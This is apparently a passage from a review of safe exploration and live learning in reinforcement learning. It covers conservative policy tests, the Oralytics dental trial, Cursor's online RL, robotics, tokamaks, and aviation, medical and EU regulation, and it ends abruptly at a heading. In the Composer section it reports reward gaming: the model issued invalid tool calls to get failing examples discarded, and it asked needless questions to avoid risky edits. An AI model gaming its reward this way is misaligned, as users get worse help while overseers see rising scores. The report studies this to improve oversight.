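An operator who deploys one approved policy collects data mainly about that policy. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, point out that near copies of it are then more likely to pass the next test, because importance sampling gives precise estimates for policies similar to the one that produced the data.

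Cohen, Yu and Wright proposed diverse exploration, which trains several policies on different random samples of the recorded episodes, tests each one and deploys all that pass. Each deployed policy controls an equal share of the new episodes. The policies may reach a goal equally well by different routes, so the agent explores through their differences and has less need for random actions that lower performance. The researchers proved that equal shares give the same average variance in the estimates as using one policy picked at random from the set. Equal shares also make it less likely that the estimates for some candidates are far less precise than for others.

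In a 4-by-4 grid world, where both methods collected 40 episodes per round, the results over 50 runs were:

| | One approved policy | Several approved policies |
|---|---|---|
| Final average return, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Average rounds until an optimal policy passed the test | 22 | 16 |
| Runs in which an optimal policy passed | 45 | 50 |

The advantage was smaller in two standard control tasks, where total return over all of training rose by 5% and 3%. It should also shrink as policies approach the optimum, because fewer good alternatives remain. The rate of wrongly approved policies stayed well below 5%. Cohen, Yu and Wright call a policy safe if it performs at least as well as the baseline on average, and they distinguish this from avoiding catastrophic states and actions.

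### Handing control to a cautious policy

Both kinds of test judge a policy before it runs. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, check every action during the episode and keep a cautious policy ready to take over. Their method, SOOPER, gets this prior policy from a simulator or from recorded data. It lets the agent take a proposed action only if

$$\text{cost so far}+\text{cautious estimate of the cost still to come}<d$$

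where *d* is the limit on constraint cost for the episode. The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and the prior policy handles everything afterwards. If the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10 and the estimate is 12, the agent may go ahead. If the estimate is 18, the prior policy acts instead. SOOPER therefore checks whether the prior policy could still cope after the action, which deals with the problem of the empty shop.

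The estimate comes from a learned model of the environment, with a penalty added wherever the model is uncertain. In practice, the researchers measure this uncertainty by training several neural networks and checking how much their predictions disagree. The agent practises inside the model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have collected from there, which encourages it to look for safe routes with higher reward. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, so that it improves the model.

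Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode and total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof requires a prior policy that is safe under every model consistent with the initial knowledge. In every state, this policy must also have no higher expected cost than the best policy that meets the limit. Finally, the model's margins of error must be correct, which neural networks do not guarantee. Because the limit applies to cost, the agent may earn less reward than the prior policy for a while as it explores.

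SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five simulated tasks where the prior policy came from a simulator with the wrong physics. It earned at least as much reward as every other method that also met the limit. It also worked from camera images and with a prior policy trained on two million recorded steps.

The researchers then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions a second. In five runs, average measured cost stayed within the limit during learning, and the car's final reward was about twice the prior policy's. Five runs are too few to rule out rare failures, and a model car that hits a tyre does little damage.

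### Does safety have to slow learning?

Caution delayed learning in the bandit and inventory examples, but it did not change how fast regret grew in the long run. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, found the same in a standard control problem, where a limit can even help the agent learn. Consider a heater that has to keep a room near a target temperature:

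$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t+w_t$$

Here *x* is the distance from the target, *u* is the amount of heating or cooling, and *w* is random disturbance. The agent is not given the values of *a* and *b*. Its penalty increases with the squares of *x* and *u*, and it must keep the expected next temperature, *ax* + *bu*, within fixed limits.

Schiffer and Janson's algorithm has a regret of about √*T* over *T* steps, which is the best possible rate even without safety limits. Earlier safe algorithms guaranteed only *T* to the power 2/3. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, this reduces the guaranteed regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

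The safety limits can speed up learning by forcing the agent to vary its response. An ordinary controller always responds in proportion to the temperature, with *u* = −*Kx*, so the next temperature depends on *a* and *b* only through *a* − *bK*. With *K* = 1, the agent cannot distinguish *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 from *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.7, since both give 0.5. When a limit forces a different response, the two pairs predict different temperatures. If the disturbances are large, this happens often enough for the agent to learn about *a* and *b* quickly. If they are small, the limits rarely interfere and barely reduce performance.

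The agent still needs a safe controller to start from, which it uses with small random variations for the first √*T* steps. The result covers systems with a single variable. Regret is relative to the best controller of a certain type that also obeys the limits, so it excludes any performance the limits rule out. A limit on the expected temperature is also weaker than a limit on the actual one. If the expected temperature is exactly at the limit and disturbances in both directions are equally likely, the room will exceed the limit half the time. Designers can leave a margin if they know the largest possible disturbance.

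### Severe events within a good average

Suppose a baseline treatment succeeds in 90% of patients and never kills anyone, while a new treatment succeeds in 96% and kills one patient in 1,000. If a death counts as an ordinary failure, the new treatment scores better on average. A conservative exploration algorithm would eventually use it freely, and with enough data the new treatment would pass the high-confidence test despite the deaths.

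Designers can give a death an extra penalty. In this example, the penalty would have to exceed the value of 60 successes before the new treatment scored worse than the baseline. With α = 0.05, conservative exploration would allow the treatment indefinitely unless the penalty exceeded the value of 105 successes.

A very large penalty creates a different problem, because Thomas and colleagues' bound subtracts a term that depends on the range of possible returns. Suppose a better treatment also succeeds in 96% of patients but never kills anyone. If returns run from 0 to 1, the test needs at least about 140 cases to show that the treatment beats the baseline, because of this term alone. If the designers score a death as −1,000, that minimum rises to about 140,000, even though no patient dies.

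A requirement on total reward also lets an agent build up permitted losses and take them all at once. After 100,000 rounds with the 90% baseline, an agent with α = 0.05 could give more than 5,000 patients in a row a treatment that always fails. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) prevents this by applying the requirement to each episode separately. If each patient is one episode, the agent could still give each patient an untested treatment with a probability of 5%, because the expected success rate would be at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 even if the treatment always failed. About one patient in 20 would then receive it.

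## Where do agents learn on live people or equipment?

Today, agents that learn on live people or equipment mostly work where a single bad action does little harm. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, describe three examples from their own clinical trials. HeartSteps encourages people to walk more, MiWaves helps young adults cut down on cannabis, and Oralytics encourages dental patients to brush their teeth. In each trial, the agent decides only whether to send a message to someone's phone, five times a day in HeartSteps and twice a day in the other two.

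### The Oralytics dental trial

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first phase of Oralytics, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles and gave each an electric toothbrush with sensors and a phone app. The agent made 140 decisions per person, choosing every morning and evening for 70 days whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on the patient's brushing or news of a small gift.

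The agent's reward was the number of seconds of good brushing, minus a penalty for prompting someone who had recently received many prompts. It chose its actions with a form of Thompson sampling. Every Sunday it updated its estimate of how much a prompt helps, given the time of day, the patient's recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether the patient had opened the app the day before. It then sent a prompt with probability

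$$\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\rho\left(f(s)^{\top}\beta\right)\right]$$

where *f*(*s*) lists those four facts and a constant, and β holds the weights that turn them into an estimated benefit. The agent is uncertain about β, so it averages over the plausible values. The function ρ rises smoothly from 0.2 to 0.8 as the estimated benefit grows.

The probability of a prompt therefore stayed between 20% and 80%. Even if the agent's model had given prompts no chance of helping, the agent would still have sent each patient about 28 of them over the 70 days. It would have explored as much as an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.4, four times the rate in the cliff-walking test. The researchers accepted this because the random choices let them measure the effect of prompts after the trial.

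The agent made only 140 decisions per person, so it pooled everyone's data into one shared model. When Trella and colleagues reran the trial in simulation, people averaged 69.7 seconds of good brushing per session with pooling and 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each person. They concluded that pooling had been worthwhile, although a gain of 0.3 seconds is very small.

### What went wrong during the trial

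The rules for trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health require researchers to register the treatment in advance, which here included the algorithm. Because engineers could not improvise changes halfway through, they prepared three fallbacks:

1. Each morning, the system sent every phone a schedule of prompts for the rest of the trial. If a phone could not get a new schedule, it followed the last one.
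2. If the agent could not produce a schedule, a random draw decided each prompt with a probability of 50%.
3. If data were missing or malformed, the system stored them but did not learn from them.

All three came into use:

| Problem | Days | Patients affected each day | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning service went down | 4 | 23 or 24 | Last schedule on the phone |
| The agent could not read its database | 3 | 1 to 5 | Random draws |
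| Data on app use were missing or malformed | 8 | 1 | Data stored but not used |

Together these problems affected about 2% of all patient-days. One occurred because, as more patients joined the trial, the agent requested data more often than another part of the system allowed, and that part stopped responding.

Staff checked a dashboard every day, and early in the trial they caught a failure that the fallbacks had missed. Very few patients had any prompts scheduled. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that the agent was working correctly, but the program that passed on its schedules had not waited long enough for them and had sent some patients blank ones. Engineers fixed this the next business day.

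MiWaves updated its policy daily and had similar trouble. On its first day, the staff removed some fraudulent participants without telling the agent, and one participant received the action meant for another. Later, its cloud computer ran out of memory twice.

Both teams also watched for agents that sent far too many or too few messages, and found none. The Oralytics staff looked for patients who had received no prompts or every possible prompt for a week. Even if everything worked, a patient at the lowest permitted probability of being sent a prompt would have about a 4% chance of a week without any, so this check could have raised false alarms. None of the faults the teams recorded came from an exploratory action or a bad policy update.

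The monitoring did not cover the timing of the prompts, which depended on the brushing times that patients had reported before the trial. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the data of 69 patients. The agent had sent them 3,319 prompts, and in 1,808 cases the patient brushed in the same half of the day. In 47.6% of those cases, the patient had brushed before the prompt arrived, so only about 29% of all prompts came before a brushing session in the same half-day. The agent still learned from the late prompts as if they could have affected brushing that was already over.

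### Did the agent learn anything?

Trella and colleagues tracked the agent's estimate of how much a prompt helped in each of 16 situations. Because such estimates can rise by chance, they checked them with a re-sampling analysis. For each situation, they simulated the whole trial 500 times with patients on whom prompts had no effect in that situation. If the real agent's estimates looked like the simulated ones, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

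They highlight three of the 16 situations:

| Time of day | Recent brushing | Recent decisions with a prompt | Opened app the day before? | Agent's estimate | Probably chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | A prompt helps | No |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | A prompt does not help | No |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | A prompt helps | Yes |

The first two results make sense, since a reminder can help more when someone brushes badly and has heard little from the app. But the researchers judged the results by comparing plots, and one of the 16 situations might stand out by luck. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be 0.8 false alarms on average. The analysis also does not show that patients brushed better than they would have with a fixed policy, because every patient in the trial had the learning agent.

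### The second phase

Trella and colleagues planned to start a second phase in spring 2025, and it is now under way. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry, *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, describes a 19-week comparison of 230 adults in two groups. One group gets the digital coaching and the other only traditional advice on brushing. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists September 2027 as the completion date, and the researchers have not yet published results on brushing.

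The entry describes reinforcement learning that adjusts the timing, frequency and content of prompts. Gullapalli and colleagues describe something more modest. The system now sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 50% and learns only when to send it:

$$\text{time of prompt}=\hat\mu-\alpha\hat\sigma$$

Here μ̂ is the predicted brushing time, σ̂ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and α sets how cautious the system is. If α is 1 and the system predicts that a patient will brush at 8:00, with an uncertainty of one hour, it schedules the prompt for 7:00. If the uncertainty is two hours, it schedules the prompt for 6:00.

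The system still learns from a live patient, but it doesn't need to explore. The toothbrush records when the patient brushes, whether or not a prompt arrives, so the system can learn the patient's brushing times without trying different prompt times. The random draws remain, but the agent no longer changes their odds.

In the first 20 patients to finish, the learned time fell within the three hours before brushing in 59% of the half-days with brushing. The times patients had reported themselves would have done so in 49%. The comparison may slightly favour the learned times, because a prompt sent then can itself lead the patient to brush soon afterwards. Even the final results will not show what learning contributes, because the control group gets no prompts.

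### Why an unwanted message was an acceptable risk

At worst, a single decision by the Oralytics agent could send an unwanted prompt or withhold a useful one. The limited number of decisions meant that even a completely broken policy could send at most two prompts a day. When Trella and colleagues built their simulated patients, they ruled out the possibility that a prompt could make someone brush worse because they considered it nonsensical.

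Harm can still build up over many messages. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, warn that too many prompts can burden people, lead them to ignore the app and make them drop out. A patient deleting the app is a trap for the agent, because no later prompt can reach that person. The penalty for frequent prompts was meant to prevent this.

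The same researchers would not give an agent this much freedom with a drug. They note that when actions can have side effects, the patient's current condition has to limit which actions the agent may choose. That would rule out a random draw with a 20% minimum for some patients.

### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor, a company that makes a program for writing software, lets its agents learn from far more people. Its Tab model suggests the next change to a programmer's code, which the programmer can accept by pressing the tab key or ignore by continuing to type. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains this model on its users' responses. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. At that rate, it received as many requests in two and a half seconds as the Oralytics agent made decisions in ten months.

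The engineers wanted Tab to stay silent unless a suggestion had a good chance of success. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward of a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best to make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things.

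Tab learns by a policy gradient method, the type of algorithm that REINFORCE belongs to:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

In this formula, *J* is the average reward, θ stands for the model's weights and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for suggestion *a* in situation *s*. The average has to be over suggestions from the current model, so after each update the engineers have to give users the new version before they can calculate the next update. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

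The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement was fewer interruptions. If they had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, rejections would have fallen from 75 to about 54.

### Live training of a coding agent

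Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can do more damage because it edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar cycle, which takes about five hours. The engineers collect billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version, turn the users' reactions into rewards and update the model's weights. They then test the new version on a set of tasks and release it only if they find no significant decline.

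The company tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions of the model. Edits by the newly trained model stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These figures are the company's own, and it gave no margins of error.

Jackson and colleagues also report two ways in which the model learned to game its reward. At first, they discarded any example in which the model had called a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command. The model then learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail, which raised its average reward. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, an attempt with a 20% chance of success scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded example scores 0. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

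The second trick was harder to spot. Composer learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The engineers noticed the fall in their monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward also makes doing nothing safer than risking a mistake, but the engineers intended that.

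In both cases, the model served users worse while its reward went up, so a drawdown calculated from the reward would have shown no drop. Random variation in the model's responses probably helped it find these tricks, but errors in the reward made it keep them, so less exploration would only have delayed the problem.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live use, because real users complain, whereas a simulator just gives a cheating model a higher score. That argument works for faults that users notice quickly. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but a security hole in their code might stay hidden for months, by which time the company could have released hundreds of newer versions. Cursor's engineers could at least correct the reward as soon as they saw a problem, whereas the Oralytics team had ruled out such changes by registering its algorithm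 in advance.

Live learning is also only the last stage of Composer's training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on text and code followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 did the reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Live training then adds real users because, as Jackson and colleagues explain, a computer is easy to simulate but the person using it is not.

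### Cooling plants and robots

An agent controlling machinery has less freedom than one working in a text editor. In 2018, DeepMind and Google described an AI system that controlled the cooling of Google's data centres. It chose new settings every five minutes, and a local control system checked them against safety limits before applying them. Operators could take over at any time. Energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system gathered data.

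*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a trial by a DeepMind team led by Jerry Luo in two commercial buildings run by outside customers. The agent started from records of the existing cooling controls and learned from further data as it ran. It cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. A poor setting in such a building usually wastes electricity or makes a room too warm, and the old controls can correct it within hours because temperatures change slowly. The team still named constraints on the equipment as one of its main difficulties.

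Robots can break things quickly, so a person often stands by while they learn. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Jianlan Luo and colleagues, 2024) showed that real robot arms could learn tasks such as fitting parts into a computer's circuit board in 1 to 2.5 hours of practice. A human operator took over when the arm was about to make a mistake, and the agent also learned from those corrections. The arms succeeded twice as often, on average, as robots that only imitated people, and worked 1.8 times as fast.

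In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot model called π\*0.6 in a slower cycle. Its robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes, and engineers retrained the model on batches of this experience and on human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots got more than twice as much done per hour and failed about half as often. The policy stays the same while the robots collect a batch, so engineers can test each new version before they use it.

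### Agents that stop learning before they start work

The best-known projects kept all exploration in a simulator when one bad action could destroy the equipment. Marc Bellemare and colleagues did this in 2020 for the balloons of Loon, a sister company of Google that provided internet access from the stratosphere. The balloons had no engine and could steer only by rising or sinking into a different wind, so an exploratory change of height in a real flight could have carried one far away. The agent learned in simulated winds, and the engineers then froze its policy and let it fly real balloons, including in a 39-day test over the Pacific. It kept them near their assigned positions better than Loon's earlier controller.

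Loon closed in 2021 for commercial reasons. Researchers at Google later released a public simulator based on the project, so others can study the problem, again without a real balloon.

Jonas Degrave and colleagues took the same approach in 2022 with a tokamak in Lausanne, a machine that holds extremely hot gas, called plasma, in a magnetic field. Their agent learned in a physics simulator to adjust the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Its frozen policy then held real plasmas in several shapes. Losing control of a plasma can damage the vessel, and if the agent had kept exploring on the real machine with only one random action in 1,000, it would have taken about ten random actions every second.

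Later work has made this kind of training faster and extended it to other tasks, but the agents still learn before they control a real machine. In 2023, Brendan Tracey and colleagues cut the training time for a new plasma shape by at least two-thirds. In 2024, Jaemin Seo and colleagues trained an agent on a model built from past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The agent then adjusted the plasma in the real tokamak to avoid an instability that can end a run.

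### What the pattern shows

| Case | What one bad action can do | When the policy changes | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | Annoy a patient | Weekly | Two prompts a day at most, fallbacks, staff checks |
| Cursor Tab | Distract a programmer | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | The programmer ignores the suggestion |
| Cursor Composer | Put a fault into someone's code | About every 5 hours | Tests before release, monitoring, the user's own review |
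| Commercial cooling | Waste energy or overheat a room | As data build up | Limits on settings, the old controls |
| Robot arms | Break a part | During practice | A person who takes over |
| Balloons | Lose the balloon | Never in flight | Training in a simulator |
| Tokamaks | Damage the vessel | Never during a run | Training in a simulator |

The table fits the idea that engineers allow live learning where mistakes do little harm and freeze the policy elsewhere. But the cases also differ in how well people can simulate them. Physicists can calculate how a plasma responds to a magnet, whereas nobody has equations for how a patient tired of reminders will respond to another one. The balloon and tokamak teams might have trained in a simulator even if crashes had done no damage, because simulated practice is quicker and a real plasma in Lausanne lasts only a few seconds.

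Composer helps to separate the two explanations. Its engineers have a good simulator for most of the task and use live learning for the part they cannot simulate. A poor simulator therefore gives engineers a reason to learn live, and they can do so acceptably when mistakes cause little harm. A hospital that wanted an agent to learn drug doses would have the same reason, but mistakes could seriously harm patients. The 1985 newborn trial shows that doctors have sometimes gone ahead even with lives at stake, when they believed the usual treatment was more dangerous. A medical device that keeps learning also raises regulatory questions that a fixed one does not.

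These seven cases are also a biased sample. Teams seldom publish failed or abandoned projects, so nobody knows how many factories or hospitals tried live learning and gave up. If 20 companies tried it on dangerous equipment and only the two that succeeded published papers, readers would see no failures, and if all 20 gave up, readers might conclude that nobody had tried. Clinical trials are a partial exception, because researchers have to register them before they start, so there is a record even of those that fail. Ghosh and colleagues chose their three trials to show failures as well as successes, which is why the public knows about the blank schedules in a toothbrushing trial and much less about what went wrong in the cooling plants.

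## What do safety regulators ask of systems that keep learning?

Safety regulators usually approve the version of a product that its maker tested. An agent that keeps learning moves away from that version once people start using it, so regulators focus mainly on changes after approval. Their rules seldom mention exploration by name.

### Learned and learning AI in aircraft

In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing while it operates.

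Even AI that has finished learning is hard to approve. In a large airliner, a catastrophic failure must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, tests alone could show this only after 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day more than 800 years. Designers therefore also break the requirement for the whole aircraft down into requirements for each system and program, and show how the design meets them. Nobody can trace the thousands of weights in a neural network back to requirements in this way, so testing becomes more important.

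The tests apply to one set of weights. Designers may retrain a network on data recorded in flight, but each new version needs its own safety assessment before any aircraft uses it. If an agent updated after every flight, an aircraft that flies four times a day would produce about 1,460 versions a year, and 100 such aircraft learning separately would produce 146,000. The FAA concludes that qualifying each version is impossible, so the safety case has to cover the learning itself.

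That is much harder to prove. For a frozen policy π, the maker has to show that the risk *r* is acceptable:

$$r(\pi)\le r_{\max}$$

For a learning rule *L*, which turns the agent's experience *h* since approval into a new policy, the maker has to show

$$r(L(h))\le r_{\max}\quad\text{for every }h\text{ that could occur}$$

If each of 20 updates could go one of two ways, there would already be about a million possible histories.

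According to the FAA, designers would have to build safety into either the operating environment or the learning process. The environment could include a filter that blocks dangerous actions, and the learning process could include a test that every update must pass.

The agency is also studying backup systems that take over when an AI system's output crosses a threshold, but so far only for learned AI. The agency asks why designers wouldn't use the backup all the time if they can guarantee that it is safe. In the server example, the reason was that turning copying off kept the queues short but left jobs waiting behind slow ones. Aircraft designers would similarly have to show that the backup is safe and that the AI system performs well enough to justify the extra risk.

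The FAA treats systems that keep learning as a research topic and a lower priority. In 2024, it expected them to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years, whereas methods for the most safety-critical learned systems, which are fixed after training, might be ready in three to five. It also said that systems that keep learning may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify any machine learning for aircraft with confidence.

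### What the European agency has proposed

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also concentrated on systems that stay fixed in use. Its non-binding 2024 concept paper covers models that developers freeze before approval. EASA postponed guidance on reinforcement learning and restricted other kinds of machine learning to less critical functions. Aircraft designers grade functions from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning only for functions no more critical than level C, and unsupervised learning, which uses examples without answers, only at level D.

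In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed new edition that adds reinforcement learning. This does not necessarily mean that the agency will accept agents that learn in flight, because a policy can be trained in a simulator and then frozen, so that it changes no more in use than any other program. Even a frozen policy may be hard to approve. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos of Delft University of Technology argue that existing aviation rules provide no adequate way to show that reinforcement learning complies with them.

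In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for formal specifications on AI. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on 120magl, a website for drone pilots, lists online learning systems among the proposal's exclusions, along with systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If this is correct, an aircraft maker could not use the proposed specifications to get a continuously learning agent approved, even if the agent could do little harm.

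Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. The second proposal had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. In September, EASA (2026) gave aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific a list of its recent AI work, which included NPA 2025-07 and the new concept paper but no second proposal. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency that month as still moving towards such requirements. The newest entries on EASA's consultation list in December concerned fire resistance and the general rules for large aeroplanes.

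Both agencies want companies to gain experience where failures do less harm. The FAA suggests experimental aircraft and small drones, and EASA aims to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

### Medical devices with updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for future updates when they first apply. They do this through a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), guidance that the agency reissued in August 2025, a plan should contain:

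1. a description of the planned changes
2. the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
3. an assessment of their effects

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release the updates described in the plan without a new application for each.

Suppose a hospital alarm detects 90% of sepsis cases, and the plan allows the maker to retrain it every three months. The maker tests each new version on cases it did not use for training and releases it only if the detection rate is at most 2 points below that of a reference version. If the reference is the previous version, the alarm could lose 2 points with every update and detect only 70% of cases after ten updates without failing a test. If the reference is the version the FDA originally reviewed, the rate cannot fall below 88%, apart from errors in the tests.

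The guidance covers both automatic updates and those that need a person's decision. Makers should state which kind they plan to use, and whether every device will get the same update or devices will adapt to particular hospitals or patients. Local adaptation makes testing harder because each version has less data.

A plan is also easier to write for retraining than for exploration. The maker of the sepsis alarm can say in advance that each version will do the same job with newer data, but the maker of an agent that searches for better drug doses doesn't know which doses the agent will find. If this second maker specified a permitted range of doses and a test for each new policy, it would still need evidence that every dose in the range is acceptable for the patients who might receive it.

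In late 2024, an FDA official said the agency had not authorised any continuously adapting device. It is unclear from the public record whether this was still true in late 2026. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices includes each device's name, maker and authorisation date, but not whether it keeps learning in use.

### Feedback loops under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act permits high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops that remain.

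Suppose an agent assigns 100 safety inspections a week to two power stations, and 10% of inspections at either station find a fault. In the first week, it happens to assign 60 inspections to station A and 40 to station B, which find about six faults at A and four at B. If the agent judges the stations by the number of faults found, it will rate A as worse and assign more inspections there, which will find still more faults. Eventually it may stop inspecting B.

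Dividing the faults by the number of inspections would show that the stations are equally good, but only while inspectors keep visiting both. If the agent has stopped sending inspectors to B, it will not detect a doubling of B's fault rate. If ten inspectors went there every week regardless of the current estimates, the expected number of recorded faults would rise from one to two when the rate doubled. Exploration helps to break the feedback loop here, so a developer who removed all exploration for safety could find it harder to comply with Article 15(4).

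The Act has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the developer specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

None of this applies yet. EU lawmakers have postponed Article 15(4) to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and safety functions in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the safety components of products such as lifts. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the amendments at the end of June.

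The article applies to aircraft only indirectly. The Act requires EU aviation rules to take its requirements for high-risk systems into account, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response.

### Limits on trading algorithms

EU rules on trading algorithms, in force since 2018, limit what an algorithm can do and control changes to it. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to test an algorithm before first using it and before any substantial update. The firm must also record each material change to the software, including who made it and who approved it. The regulation has no separate category for algorithms that change themselves, so it does not specify how many small automatic updates amount to a substantial one.

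Its other controls apply to an algorithm's orders whether or not the algorithm has learned anything since its last test. Firms must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. They must also stop a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a staff member restarts it, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately.

These limits also apply when the agent explores. Suppose a firm sets a maximum of €20,000 per order, a maximum deviation of 2% from the market price and a stop after 50 trades. A bad price can then cost at most €400 per trade, or €20,000 before someone has to restart the strategy. The firm can calculate this maximum without knowing what the agent will learn. It could lose more if the market moves after it has bought, so it also needs a limit on its total holdings.

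### Rules on change and rules on exploration

Limits on orders restrict the actions an agent can explore, whereas the FAA's categories depend on whether a system changes. Exploring and changing overlap only partly, because a frozen policy can still act at random and a system can learn without exploring.

| System | Acts at random in use? | Changes in use? | FAA category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy that takes its top choice | No | No | Learned |
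| Frozen policy that samples its actions | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Predictor that learns from what it observes | No | Yes | Learning |
| Agent that explores and updates its policy | Yes | Yes | Learning |

The FAA describes learned AI as static but also as "fixed and deterministic", so it is unclear whether the category includes a frozen policy that samples its actions, which is static but not deterministic. If the FAA accepted such a policy as learned AI, a designer could approve one version, let it try actions at random in use, and train the next version on the results. The agency would assess every version, but exploration would continue between assessments, so each assessment would have to cover the random actions as well as the policy's usual choices.

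A predictor that only observes might face stricter rules even if it never tries a doubtful action. In its second phase, for example, Oralytics doesn't have to vary the time of its prompts to learn when patients brush their teeth. An aircraft component that learned this way would count as learning AI because its predictions change.

Medicine's older rules on research with people deal with exploration more directly. Researchers who assign treatments at random generally need an ethics committee's approval and the participants' informed consent, even if the odds of receiving each treatment never change. In the United States, they also need the FDA's permission to test a device that poses a serious risk. Oralytics was a registered clinical trial, but a hospital that updates a prediction model from its ordinary records might not be running a trial.

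Article 60 of the AI Act also lets developers test many high-risk systems on real people before sale, for up to six months with one possible extension of six more. Participants usually have to give informed consent, and someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This last condition permits recoverable losses but excludes actions that lead into a trap. For example, an employer can reverse an agent's decision to reject a job application, but nobody can undo the harm if an agent cuts off the power to a patient's ventilator.

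*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) considers safety beyond the exploration phase. It takes an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning and adapts it to reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. A record of safe exploration in training would not be enough to show that such a vehicle is safe, because the policy could still fail in places that training did not cover.

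### The risk of keeping an old version

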